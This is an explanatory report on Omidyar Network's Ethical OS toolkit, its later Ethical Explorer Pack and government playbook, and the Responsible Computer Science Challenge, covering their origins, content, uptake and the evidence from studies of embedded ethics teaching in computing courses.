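# The Ethical OS toolkit and the Responsible Computer Science Challenge: Omidyar Network's programs for ethics in technology

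## What were the two programs, and what problem were they meant to solve?

The Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, is a free workbook that helps people who build technology think about the harm their products might do. The Responsible Computer Science Challenge is a grant competition that pays universities to teach ethics in their computing courses. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm in Silicon Valley, launched both in 2018, two months apart. It partnered with the Institute for the Future on the workbook, and with Mozilla (the organization behind the Firefox browser), Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies on the Challenge. Explore AI Ethics' *Ethical OS Toolkit* (2018) describes the workbook as a deck of 78 slides; it is not software, despite its name.

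The main dates are these:

- 7 August 2018: Omidyar Network and the Institute for the Future publish the Ethical OS.
- 10 October 2018: the Challenge opens, with public support from 35 technology leaders, as Nazerian reported in *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms* (2018).
- April 2019: Omidyar Network and its partners make the first awards, to 17 projects at US colleges and universities.
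- 15 July 2020: the firm brings out a successor to the workbook, which Drinkwater (2020), in *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*, presented as a kit for workers at startups and smaller companies.
- 2026: the Challenge, since 2023 the Responsible Computing Challenge, reaches its third US round, for which Mozilla lists nine universities.

### The firm, its lab and the futurists

After eBay went public in 1998, its founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam set up an ordinary foundation but found the form limiting. According to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019), they formed Omidyar Network in 2004 as a limited liability company so that they could invest in businesses with a social purpose as well as give grants to nonprofits. It still has both a foundation and an investment company. By early 2019 it had committed $1.4 billion to more than 700 organizations,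 about half as investments and half as grants.

For most of those years the firm had preached the benefits of technology. In 2018 its new managing partner, Mike Kubzansky, ran its first strategic review in a decade, and the firm came out of it more critical of technology and of capitalism too. (It has kept moving that way: The 19th (2025) reported a new mission centered on who benefits from AI and other digital technology.)

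As part of this turn, the firm set up the Tech and Society Solutions Lab around the same time. The lab's stated aim was to help technologists "prevent, mitigate, and correct" the damage their products do to society. Its leader, Paula Goldman, had previously led the firm's work on impact investing (investment for social as well as financial return), according to Worth. The lab backed the Center for Humane Technology, which the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris co-founded, and helped fund independent academic research on Facebook's role in elections. Six days before the Ethical OS appeared, an ethics center at Santa Clara University released another ethics toolkit for technology companies with funding from Omidyar Network (*Ethics in Tech*, 2018).

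The Institute for the Future is a nonprofit in Palo Alto that turned 50 in 2018. It practices foresight, which means imagining several possible futures in a structured way to make better choices now. Its staff insist that this differs from forecasting. The Institute's *Designing an Ethical Operating System* states that the purpose of thinking about the future is to be ready for it, since nobody can predict it. Jane McGonigal, a game designer who directs the Institute's games research, compared the exercise to playing the future in advance, while there is still time to change strategy.

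### The mood of 2016 to 2018

Both programs came out of two bad years for social media's reputation. After the Brexit vote and the US presidential election of 2016, researchers and journalists began to document how much of the political material online was false, automated or foreign. *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (Deb, Donohue and Glaisyer, 2017) cited an estimate that highly automated accounts had produced close to 18% of Twitter traffic about the American election. The Economist's *Do social media threaten democracy?* (2017) reported Facebook's acknowledgment that 146 million users may have seen Russian misinformation between January 2015 and August 2017, along with a count of 1,108 Russian-linked videos on YouTube. That same week, Facebook, Twitter and Google testified before Congress. The Cambridge Analytica affair followed in 2018, over a political consultancy that had obtained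 the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Congress was holding more hearings that September when McGonigal explained the new toolkit on the radio, in Marketplace's *A new toolkit to help tech companies be more ethical*.

Some people who had grown rich from these companies began to voice regret. *In an Era of Tech Regret* names Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, among a growing number of former insiders expressing guilt, and treats the Challenge as an example of technology donors trying to repair the damage their own industry had done. In Columbia Journalism Review, Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, recalled feeling bound to speak because he had profited from the company. The programs, though, rely on a different idea, that technology's consequences surprised the people who built it. McGonigal told Marketplace that nobody expected a site for rating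 college classmates to become the most important platform on the planet ten years later. Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist and a funder of the Challenge, said that an engineer cannot predict every consequence of what he builds.

*Silicon Valley Can't Destroy Democracy Without Our Help* (2017), an article on the website of Rep. Ro Khanna's office, called the blame directed at technology companies close to scapegoating and described Facebook and Twitter as mirrors of a divided country.

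### What Pierre Omidyar said, and what the firm said

Press coverage tends to conflate Pierre Omidyar with Omidyar Network. Farber's *Ebay Founder Pierre Omidyar Pledges $100 Million to Fight 'Fake News'* (2017) credits the founder in its headline but describes one of the firm's programs paying out the first grants. Similarly, the Benton Institute's *eBay Founder Pierre Omidyar is the Money Behind the Center* (2018) relays an Axios headline about the Center for Humane Technology, which the firm lists among the lab's partnerships. The headlines are not exactly wrong, since the fortune is his. But Kubzansky told Inside Philanthropy that Omidyar sits on the board, engages mainly with big strategic questions and takes no part in day-to-day grant decisions.

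The launch documents fit that account. Omidyar Network's release on the Ethical OS quotes Goldman, her colleague Raina Kumra, two people from the Institute and a partner at Techstars, which supports startups. The Challenge's launch post quotes five people, including Goldman and Newmark. Both documents mention Pierre Omidyar only in the standard closing paragraph, as a founder of the firm, which is not enough to attribute the programs' reasoning to him.

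On 9 October 2017, Omidyar published an opinion piece in The Washington Post. MediaPost's *Are Social Giants Killing Democracy?* quotes its central charge, that "the monetization and manipulation of information is swiftly tearing us apart." In a signed post the same day, Omidyar wrote that a remedy would need government, the technology industry and civil society. The post took its title from the paper by Deb and colleagues, *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2017). A third text with that title, published by Democracy Fund in 2017, includes another passage from the opinion piece, in which Omidyar recalled that online commerce had needed new regulations and policies and asked social media companies to help lead "the development and enforcement of clear industry safeguards."

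In 2017 Omidyar thought the way platforms make money was part of the problem. He pointed to regulation as a precedent, but he still looked to the companies to lead. In a 2018 Q&A about the Facebook research, his firm, Omidyar Network, cited his "deep commitment" to dealing with technology's unintended consequences, the problem both programs started from.

### The diagnosis

No single document sets out the whole argument behind the programs, but the launch materials agree closely enough to put it together.

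When the Ethical OS toolkit came out, Samuel Woolley of the Institute for the Future said that most people who create technology hope to improve the world, and that they need safeguards so that others do not corrupt their ideas. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Ethical OS Risk Mitigation Manual* (2022) reproduces a line from the toolkit's manual about the danger once a product reaches scale, when "all bets are off."

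Founders, engineers and investors concentrate on the problem they set out to solve and overlook the new ones they might create, according to the case study *Ethical OS Toolkit*. It carries the names of the Institute, Omidyar Network and Juggernaut, an agency that Kumra founded. The case study calls this tendency a bias, meaning a habit that practice can correct. Goldman traced the habit to university. In Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, she argued that a department that treats ethics as "an opt-in" teaches students that ethics is an afterthought and not part of writing code.

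Timing is also a problem. According to the case study, a technology typically takes about ten years to go from nothing to massive disruption, with Facebook, Bitcoin and Uber as examples. People usually start to assess a technology at the end of that period, when it is already widespread and hard to change. Marina Gorbis, the Institute's director, said that once you have built something, you cannot take it back. A little time spent considering possible harms in the first year should therefore be far more useful than extensive repairs in the tenth.

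The Ethical OS toolkit gives working teams scenarios to stretch their imagination and a checklist for evaluating a product. Goldman modeled it on computer security, where the industry already had standards for reducing risk. The Responsible Computer Science Challenge is meant to train students before they join those teams.

The case study states that to make ethical decisions about technology you must "essentially be able to predict the future." This is in some tension with the Institute, which says foresight does not predict the future, and with Newmark, who says engineers cannot predict it. Read charitably, the case study means that a team that looks for risks will catch more of them than a team that doesn't. That seems plausible and may be enough to justify a free workbook, but it is much weaker than the case study's hope of preventing the big risks to truth, democracy and mental health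 before they catch everyone off guard again.

Companies also need a reason to act on the harms they foresee, and the lab thought they had one because harm was becoming bad for business. In its answers on the Facebook research, the firm pointed to how markets had reacted to Facebook's troubles and predicted "an industry shift." Molly Wood, who interviewed McGonigal for Marketplace, asked how much a new way of thinking could do against incentives worth billions of dollars. McGonigal replied that more than a thousand people at Google had just signed a letter demanding openness about the company's work in China, and that firms would have to behave if they wanted to keep such employees. On either answer, the workbook is not enough by itself, because someone with leverage, such as a shareholder or an engineer the company cannot spare, also has to want the company to prevent harm.

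### What the diagnosis leaves alone

The programs are not meant to change the law, who owns and controls technology companies, or how those companies earn money. The Ethical OS includes questions about addiction and the sale of data, so a team that uses it will end up discussing its company's business model, but the team members usually have no power to replace that model.

This view is narrower than the one the firm's own staff had taken ten months earlier. Deb and colleagues wrote that the platforms' model was to capture attention and sell it to advertisers, argued that false news helps that model by keeping users on the site, and complained about the lack of regulation. They also described a Myanmar organization that reported hate speech to Facebook and found that the company eventually removed only 10% of the posts. The language of unintended consequences fits this case badly. Better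 foresight might have helped when Facebook entered the country, but by the time of those reports, people were telling the company about the hate speech directly.

In fairness, the firm was working on law as well, through other staff. It described its Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative as a complement to the lab, with a focus on independent media, policy and advocacy. Its director of policy and advocacy, Ben Scott, co-wrote a policy agenda against online misinformation that came out eight days before the Challenge opened, as Shorenstein Center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy* lists. Paris Peace Forum's *Digital Democracy Charter* (2018) presents another Omidyar Network project of that year, which called for "a public policy response" to disinformation. The omission looks like a division of labor, then, and the lab had the half that relied on persuasion. (In 2020 Deb and Rossi, writing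 for the firm, blamed self-regulation for much of what the technology giants had done.)

The Ethical OS, the lab's half, is an example of what this report calls voluntary tech ethics: guides, codes, training and commitments that no law requires and no outside body enforces. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, by contrast, lets the state fine a social media company up to $57 million if it fails to remove "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours, as Deb and colleagues explain. No company is fined for ignoring the Ethical OS, or for working through the checklist, finding a serious risk and shipping the product anyway. The German rule is much narrower, since it applies only to illegal content that has already been posted. A team can use the workbook to consider harms that no legislature has yet thought about, but the company decides whether to act on them.

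## What does the Ethical OS ask a team to do, and who used it?

The Ethical OS presents a team with 14 scenarios, then a checklist of 21 questions, then seven strategies. Omidyar Network released it as a beta version and invited comments.

### The scenarios

The scenarios come first because the designers thought that people who build things need practice imagining how those things could go wrong. Each scenario describes a risky future that grows out of a technology already on its way. The scenarios are based on signals, which are real, current events or products that may point to a larger change. For example, if a care home bought a talking robot to keep its residents company, that would be a signal. A scenario based on it might describe life ten years later (the designers' usual horizon), when most old people talk to a machine more often than to their children.

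Explore AI Ethics' *Ethical OS Toolkit* describes a classroom exercise in which students read all 14 scenarios, pick one that interests them and list the harms that might arise in it. It also describes an exercise in which students collect their own signals from the news, journals and conference talks.

McGonigal, of the Institute for the Future, feared that Silicon Valley would fall into "Post-Traumatic Innovation", in which it fixes the last scandal and misses the next one. Signals only partly protect against this, because someone must notice something before it can serve as a signal. The method is therefore probably better at extrapolating from known problems than at finding new ones.

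### The checklist

The 21 questions fall into eight risk zones. Bibbs, Wolfe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing the Future of Social Work Tech Habits of Mind*, explain what a team considers in each:

- Truth, disinformation and propaganda: how somebody could attack or distort the information that the product carries.
- Addiction and the dopamine economy: what heavy use does to people's minds and bodies, and to the way they treat one another. (Dopamine is a brain chemical involved in reward, and the phrase refers to businesses that earn more the longer people stay.)
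- Economic and asset inequalities: who gets access to the technology, who profits from it and whose jobs it replaces.
- Machine ethics and algorithmic biases: human prejudice in algorithms and in the data behind them, and who answers for it when an algorithm misidentifies someone or judges them unfairly.
- Surveillance state: how governments or militias could turn the product on their opponents, and how a long trail of data might narrow a person's opportunities years later.
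- Data control and monetization: what the company collects, whether it sells the data, what rights users have and how the company keeps the data safe. On Bibbs and colleagues' reading, an ethical company would even need a plan for sharing the profits.
- Implicit trust and user understanding: what users take on trust about the product and how much of it they understand.
- Hateful and criminal actors: how people could use the product to spread hatred or commit crimes, and what duty its makers have to prevent that.

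Some secondary lists of the zones are incomplete. In *EthicalOS*, the law firm Foley Hoag announced eight zones but named only seven. It left out data control and monetization, although it quoted the questions about data. Coyote Communications (2018) lists all eight.

The designers want a team to consider every question, including those that seem irrelevant. The partners' case study, *Ethical OS Toolkit*, gives the example of a drone company, which will already have thought about privacy and weapons, but perhaps not about what happens to society when drones are everywhere and an authoritarian government can use them. Covering every question is the checklist's best feature, because a team left to itself will discuss the risks it already knows. But the eight headings look a lot like the main news topics of 2017, and a risk that fits none of them has no obvious place.

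### The strategies

The last part is about what companies, investors, governments and the public could do together. The most developed idea in the case study is the ethical bounty hunter. Software companies already pay hackers who report security flaws, and under this proposal they would also pay outsiders who identify social risks in areas such as mental health, democracy and structural racism. The bounty hunters might have an annual convention on the scale of Def Con, the hacker gathering. Another strategy is an oath for people who work with data, like the one doctors take.

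The bounty would correct a weakness of the checklist, which relies on a team to find fault with its own work. But someone who reports a "risk to democracy" can't prove it the way a hacker proves a security flaw by breaking in, and the company that would pay the bounty also decides whether the report has any value. Most of the strategies are also too big for a product team. Six engineers who can answer 21 questions in a week still can't found a profession with an oath. In the classroom version, students vote for their favorite strategy and imagine how it might play out. Most product teams could do only about that much with the strategies.

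### A worked example: the companion app

This case is the author's illustration. The company is imaginary, but the questions in quotation marks are real ones from the toolkit.

Six people are building an AI companion, a character that has a name and a voice and remembers what the user told it yesterday. It costs $12 a month after a free first month. The team sets aside an afternoon for the risk zones on addiction, data control and user understanding.

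They start with "How could you design a system that encourages moderate use?" The designer suggests a reminder to take a break after an hour. An engineer points out that the app currently encourages more use by sending users an "I miss you" message when they stay away for two days. They agree to drop the message, but none of them knows what moderate use of a companion is. An hour a day may be harmless for one user but replace the time another used to spend on the phone with a sister.

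The next question is "What data are you collecting from users?" The team collects every conversation, the voice recordings, the times of day and the payment details. The question after that is "Do you really need to collect it?" The team needs the conversations because the companion would otherwise forget them, but it does not need the recordings once the software has turned them into text. The team can answer no to "Are you selling it?", but it sends each message to the outside firm whose language model writes the replies, and it has never told users so. The toolkit also has a question about what happens if someone's data leaks. The team has no plan for that, and the conversations include things that users have not told their spouses.

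The next questions are about user understanding. One is "Are the terms of service easy to read, access, and understand?" The terms run to 9,000 words. Another is "Could your product or business do anything your users are unaware of?" It already does, because two employees read a sample of conversations every week to check quality, and most users surely assume that nobody reads them.

By six o'clock the team has a decent list of changes to make: delete the recordings, write a one-page summary of the terms, tell users who reads their conversations, plan for a leak, add the break reminder and drop the "I miss you" message. On Monday the head of marketing shows that this message brings back one in six lapsed users, and the founder decides to keep it.

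The Ethical OS has no rules, so the founder of the companion app did not break any. It sets no threshold at which a risk becomes too great, does not specify who must decide, and never requires a team to stop. According to Foley Hoag's summary, companies should work the questions into their design requirements "as appropriate", and the founder decided that doing so was not appropriate.

There is a case for leaving this open, since no single limit would suit both a drone and a dating app, and a stricter document might have attracted fewer volunteers. Coyote Communications noted that the toolkit's questions do not really have right or wrong answers. That is fine for starting a discussion, but Goldman and Kumra, of Omidyar Network's lab, wanted more. Learning Guild's *Ethics Toolkit Aims to Forestall Harms, Abuses of Technology* quotes their hope of building safeguards "directly into our design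 and development processes." The designers could have added one page to the 78-page deck to have each team write down its own limit before anyone saw the revenue figures and name one person with the power to delay a release.

### Who used it

Most of what anyone knows about uptake comes from the organizations that made or taught the toolkit.

| Use | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots at launch, August 2018 | nearly 20 technology companies, schools and startups | Omidyar Network |
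| Companies that learned to apply the checklist | over 200 | Juggernaut, in the case study *Ethical OS Toolkit* |
| People who trained through Coursera, an online learning platform | more than 10,000 | the Institute, in the same case study |
| Training for US mayors and the California legislature | no number | the Institute, in the same case study |

The case study appears to date from early 2020, since it describes the Ethical Explorer Pack as due later that year. The figures are all plausible, but they count different things. The Coursera number covers everyone who had trained in a five-course series on futures thinking. The toolkit was a centerpiece of the series, but many of those people may never have had a product to examine. The launch figure includes schools, which Foley Hoag left out when it referred to 20 companies. Juggernaut's 200 companies are the closest to real use, because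 the agency taught them to apply the checklist to their own products. It regularly held workshops for companies in venture investors' portfolios.

Mozilla and Techstars were among the organizations that piloted the toolkit. Cody Simms, a partner at Techstars, hoped the partnership would help its network of more than 1,500 startups. Yoav Schlesinger, from Goldman's lab, presented the toolkit at Google in a 52-minute talk. An online course on technology ethics has a lesson called *Risk zone 2*, which puts the zones on a "wheel of misfortune". The toolkit spread well, but it is hard to know how many people used it on something they were about to ship.

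The outside evidence is more limited. The software consultancy Thoughtworks regularly rates tools and techniques. Its *Ethical OS* (2019) rated the toolkit "Assess", the second lowest of four ratings, and mentioned "good feedback" without details. Bibbs and colleagues, social work scholars, rewrote the zones as questions for their profession, such as who controls the data an agency's software collects about its clients. They suspected the toolkit might suffer from "the tech insider view of its authors" and called their paper "an orientation, not an endorsement."

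OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, has a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In June 2025, its entry for the *Ethical OS Toolkit* listed no use cases, though it invited users to submit them. This is weak evidence of disuse, since product managers have little reason to report to the OECD. Still, with 200 companies trained, one might have expected a submission in seven years.

No published study appears to have followed a product far enough to show that a company changed, delayed or dropped it because of the Ethical OS. Companies seldom announce why they abandoned a feature, so there may be undocumented cases. The closest thing to a test is a pilot case study by Lilley, Currie and colleagues (2020). *Using the Ethical OS Toolkit to Mitigate the Risk of Unintended Consequences* applied the toolkit to user experience work, the design of how people interact with a product. It found that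 the toolkit can reveal possible consequences that might otherwise have stayed hidden or been recognized much later. That supports the designers' basic claim that people who look for risks find more of them. But the finding only concerns what people notice, and the founder of the companion app noticed the problem too. Berkman Klein Center's *Industry efforts aren’t about to disrupt tech’s ethics problem* (2019) quotes Sara Watson, who thought that efforts of this kind "just can't build the future alone."

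### The card deck for workers

The Ethical OS has a Creative Commons license that lets anyone adapt it for noncommercial use, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI). Its two makers later produced separate successors for different readers.

Omidyar Network released its new kit first, in July 2020. By then Goldman had moved to Salesforce, the business software company, to lead its work on the ethical use of technology. Sarah Drinkwater, who had spent more than six years at Google, presented the kit, and the design studio Artefact turned the old document into a deck of cards. Artefact's *The Ethical Explorer Pack* describes eight cards, one for each risk zone. Each card has three types of questions: some to establish where a team stands, some to anticipate risk and some for teams that want radical change. Drinkwater also lists a blank card for risks the other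 eight miss, a field guide and, for people who order the physical kit, stickers.

The Ethical OS was already intended partly for product managers and engineers, but its 2018 launch material described companies taking "proactive measures." In 2020, Drinkwater wrote that not every company has a culture that welcomes open discussion of product decisions, and that starting one can be intimidating. The newer kit is for the person who has to start that discussion anyway, so the field guide has advice on winning support inside the organization. In Built In's *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide*, Drinkwater linked the growing interest in responsible technology to employee activism and unionization, and said that many of the most dominant companies do not help people "be and do more." Equipping staff makes sense if leaders will not take the initiative, but it also leaves the problem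 to people with less power to solve it. Built In described the kit's purpose as helping them make a business case, which does little for an engineer who has a good ethical argument but no business case to make.

Designers and product owners helped shape the revised zones, which Cool Hunting's *Omidyar Network + Artefact's "The Ethical Explorer Pack" Tech Toolkit* lists as exclusion, outsized power, surveillance, disinformation, bad actors, addiction, algorithmic bias and data control. Most are old zones with shorter names. The surveillance zone no longer has "state" in its name, and the sample question in Thoughtworks' *Ethical Explorer* (2021) is about whether someone could use the product to track other users, so the zone now covers tracking by individuals as well as by governments. Exclusion roughly replaces economic inequality. User understanding no longer has its own zone, and its closest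 equivalent is the question on the data control card, "How will we enable transparency?"

Outsized power is new. Its guiding question, "How will we promote choice?", introduces a subject that the 2018 zones barely touched, the dominance of a few companies over their users and rivals. The addition is welcome but odd for an audience of startups and smaller companies, since few of them are dominant. Workers at a very large company could also use the card, but they would be raising the subject on which their employer is least likely to give way.

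Cool Hunting reported that thousands of people had downloaded or ordered the kit. Thoughtworks rated the Pack "Trial", one step above the "Assess" rating it had given the Ethical OS, and reported "some productive conversations" from using the Pack. Like its predecessor, the Pack has no stopping rule. Drinkwater told Cool Hunting that the cards "don't tell the tech workers what to do."

### The playbook for governments

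The Institute published a successor to the toolkit in spring 2021, after its work with mayors and legislators had shown a demand for one. *A Playbook for Ethical Technology Governance* (Dunagan and Lipsett, 2021) describes five new risk zones for officials: artificial intelligence, climate, equity, law enforcement and public health. Each zone has one scenario from the present or near future and one set ten years ahead. In one scenario, an AI system decides when people may drive to work. Traffic improves for everyone, but each driver occasionally has to give something up.

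Officials then work through a decision tree, imagining one good outcome and one bad outcome of a policy choice. For the bad outcome, they consider how to repair it and what they could have done differently. For the good one, they consider what good and bad effects might follow from it. Finally, they judge the choice against the values of their civil service. This comes closer to making a decision than anything in the Ethical OS, and the officials may have the authority to make it.

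The tree replaced a more open exercise, the Futures Wheel, in which people brainstorm several rounds of consequences and draw the links between them. When the Institute tested the wheel with experts and colleagues, it found that people needed a facilitator or a long explanation to use it. Dunagan and Lipsett accept that two branches hide a lot of complexity, and that an outcome that is good for one group may be bad for another. The difficulty people had with the wheel also casts some doubt on the older toolkit, since the 200 companies that had a trainer may have got much more from the Ethical OS than the unknown number that only downloaded the slides.

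The Pack was still free to download in 2021, when Push Conference offered a workshop on it with Drinkwater. Omidyar Network's announcement of it was still online in August 2026, though the firm may no longer send out the cards. The original toolkit has become harder to find. Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for its risk manual links to an archived copy of the Institute's playbook page, which has a guide for civil servants instead of the 2018 checklist. A European directory of tools for responsible computing still listed the *Ethical OS Toolkit* as free in August 2026, but gave the playbook page as its official website.

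## What did the Challenge pay for, and what did students learn?

The funders of the Responsible Computer Science Challenge offered up to $3.5 million in two stages. First-stage winners could receive up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot an idea, and the most promising projects could then receive up to $200,000 each to spread their work.

Nineteen judges from universities, community organizations and the technology industry spent three weeks choosing the 17 first-stage winners of April 2019. Omidyar Network put the cost of this stage at $2.47 million, or about $145,000 per winner, so most must have received close to the maximum. The winners ranged from Harvard to Miami Dade, a community college. Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* says their computing programs had between 87 and 3,650 students and that they would release their materials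 openly. Roughly $1 million remained for the second stage, enough for only five full-size awards. The Challenge therefore spent much more on developing new teaching than on spreading it.

### Why teach ethics inside technical courses?

Goldman's argument that optional ethics looks like an afterthought has shaped the rules from the start. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity*, the call for the 2026 round, excludes any standalone ethics course "without curricular integration." Teaching ethics within technical courses is called embedded ethics, and it usually takes the form of modules, short units of one or two class meetings.

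Harvard's teachers came to the same view by watching their students. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) describes two popular electives on ethics and technology in which even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once absorbed in a design task. Harvard's program therefore tries to make ethical thinking a habit. Its founders expected modules in many courses to have a compounding effect, though they did not expect any single module to change a student.

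There are also practical reasons to use modules. Computing degrees are already crowded, and many computing professors have no training in ethics or would rather not teach it. Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, add that a philosophy department may be too small to teach a full course to every computing major. A module avoids these problems, but it is short. A student might spend three hours on ethics in a semester of machine learning, so the module's value depends on whether that is enough time to have any effect.

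### Four ways to do it

Harvard sends a philosopher into the computing class. In the machine learning course, the philosopher explains theories of wrongful discrimination and then describes an employer whose hiring procedure has a sound business rationale but produces results that correlate with race. Students debate whether this is discrimination. For homework, they design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices. Grosz and colleagues estimate that the module takes about three hours of the professor's time, and that a philosopher working 14 to 20 hours a week can cover three or four courses a term.

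Students can easily skip a visiting philosopher's session, though. The Harvard Crimson's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a student's account from 2023, describes a session that about 50 of nearly 200 enrolled students attended. The speaker spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of the word "responsible". This was one class, two days after a midterm, but Grosz and colleagues had warned about the same risk. They advise the professor to attend and to count the assignment toward the grade.

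Georgia Tech, working with Georgia State, uses role play. Students take sides in disputes, such as one over self-driving buses or one over a university that wants to use AI to assess applicants. Each exercise comes with documents, talking points, and materials that train teaching assistants to run it in other courses. The exercises don't require a philosopher in class, and they make students argue for interests that may not be their own.

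The team from Utah, Haverford and Brown rewrote the homework so that the problems students already had to solve in an algorithms course dealt with issues such as criminal justice or the environment. When students study the algorithms behind bitcoin mining, for example, they also look at how much energy mining uses. Students can't skip the ethics lesson without skipping the homework, but they might solve the technical part and treat the rest as background.

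The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) proposed using red teams, which in computer security are groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. UMBC's red teams would examine other students' projects for harm they might do to society. This method is the closest to the Ethical OS, except that outsiders examine the project. UMBC also rebuilt an introductory course around regular student-led discussions. UMBC (2019) reported that Helena Mentis, who ran the project, wanted to raise ethical challenges "every week".

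No published study appears to have compared these four methods on similar students, so the choice between them still rests on cost and taste.

### What the studies found

Nearly all the evidence is about students' attitudes and confidence. There is little on how well they reason about ethics and almost none on what they do at work.

The most detailed study of a Challenge project is *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, from Northeastern University. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues surveyed students before and after modules in five courses in the fall of 2021. The Challenge's grant paid for the study, and two of the researchers taught the modules, but the team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, which limited its ability to pick out flattering results afterwards.

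In one module, students played an online game in which they tried to design a fair hiring procedure, then discussed whether any group had succeeded. In another, they decided whom a self-driving car should hit. Of the 416 students in the courses, 189 gave usable answers both times. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column shows each change divided by the spread of the answers, which is calculated from the standard errors that Kopec and colleagues published.

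| Statement | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.38 |
| It is important to consider the moral implications of each design choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.13 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible (the modules argue against this) | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.10 |
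| Before enrolling, I was confident that I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.06 |

The final statement serves as a check because it concerns the past, so the answers to it should not have changed. Yet they moved by as many points as the answers to the second statement. After Kopec and colleagues allowed for this, only the changes on the first and third statements were still statistically significant, one of them moderate and the other small. There was also no comparison group, so the rest of the course or the news that fall could have contributed. However, many students had little room to improve, since 64% had already given the strongest possible answer to the second statement before the module began.

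Students were much more positive when asked directly about the modules. They agreed that the modules had made them better at noticing ethical implications (an average of 4.13) and had motivated them to deal with ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). They did not agree that the modules had improved their programming (2.58), which Kopec and colleagues take as a sign that students were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. That is only partly reassuring, because a polite student could rate the ethics teaching generously and still say that it had not improved their programming.

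The University of Toronto, which runs a similar program without a Challenge grant, did have a comparison group. Its 2022 study added two modules on pandemic contact tracing to one introductory course, in which students argued for an assigned party, such as health officials or people who put privacy first. Students in a different introductory course got no modules. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary, reports scores on a 42-point scale of interest in ethical issues and confidence in handling them. Average scores rose from 28.14 to 32.39 among the 217 students with modules, and from 27.87 to 28.21 among the 624 without them. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is large for two modules. But the study did not assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed in other ways, including the share of women (24% in the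 group with modules and 38% in the other).

Toronto's next study is evidence against a compounding effect. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of a first module was repeatable, but several modules in one semester raised confidence no further. Scores fell between semesters, and a later module restored them to their earlier level. The abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* concludes that "more is not necessarily better" and that a modest number of modules over a degree may be enough, which would help departments with small budgets. This also suggests that, at least for attitudes, later modules restore earlier gains rather than add to them.

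The best evidence from the Challenge suggests that students' skill was limited. McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Computing*, followed first-year students at UMBC who all covered the same basic material. One group also had peer discussions throughout the course. According to Mozilla's 2022 review of the Challenge, the students could see that technology put some people at greater risk because of their race, gender or, to some extent, age, but struggled to work out who was responsible for those risks and what to do about them. Over the longer term, they tended to remember and apply the ethics that related to their own identity.

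Kopec and colleagues did not test students' reasoning. The existing tests were designed for other purposes, and some take a lot of work to grade. Northeastern had no philosophy graduate students to do the grading.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies are larger or closer to working life, but none evaluates a Challenge course directly. Shrestha's *Starting with DEI and Ethics* reported surveys of 451 students over three years in a required first-year course that spent five of its 18 sessions on ethics and on diversity, equity and inclusion. In another before-and-after result on attitudes, students came to see both subjects as more important.

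Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 computing students and professionals for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025). (Casey Fiesler also led the Challenge's project at the University of Colorado, Boulder.) Respondents who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident about handling ethical issues and more inclined to believe that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns. The standardized coefficients, which work roughly like correlations, were 0.30 and 0.27. More surprisingly, these respondents were also more likely to think that technology can solve any problem given enough resources (0.17). Some teaching may present ethical problems as puzzles with technical answers, which Northeastern's modules try to prevent. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, it is also possible that optimists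 sign up for ethics courses. The question was about dedicated courses, so the pattern may not hold for modules.

Padiyath and colleagues also have some evidence on conduct. Among 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who reported acting on it scored higher on both confidence and trust in the workplace. Again, it is hard to know which came first, since someone who speaks up and is listened to will probably feel more confident afterwards.

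At Toronto, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether students on work placements were better at recognizing ethical issues and whether they felt that the modules had helped them. Their paper, *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, suggests that modules can help, though it calls for further assessment. This is the most relevant study of embedded ethics so far. Still, students who recognize a problem and feel well prepared for it may build the product as instructed anyway.

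The job search is a harsher test because students may have to give something up to act ethically. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Of six named factors they looked for in a job, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Some respondents had applied to companies whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns. When told of the conflict, only 55% of these applicants said they were now less likely to apply.

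This does not show that ethics teaching fails, because the sample was small and self-selected, and it included no students without such teaching, who might have cared even less. One finding is encouraging for embedded ethics. About 22% of respondents felt strongly about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that people in their field did. Students seem to underestimate how much their peers care, and an hour of open discussion in a required course might be enough to correct that.

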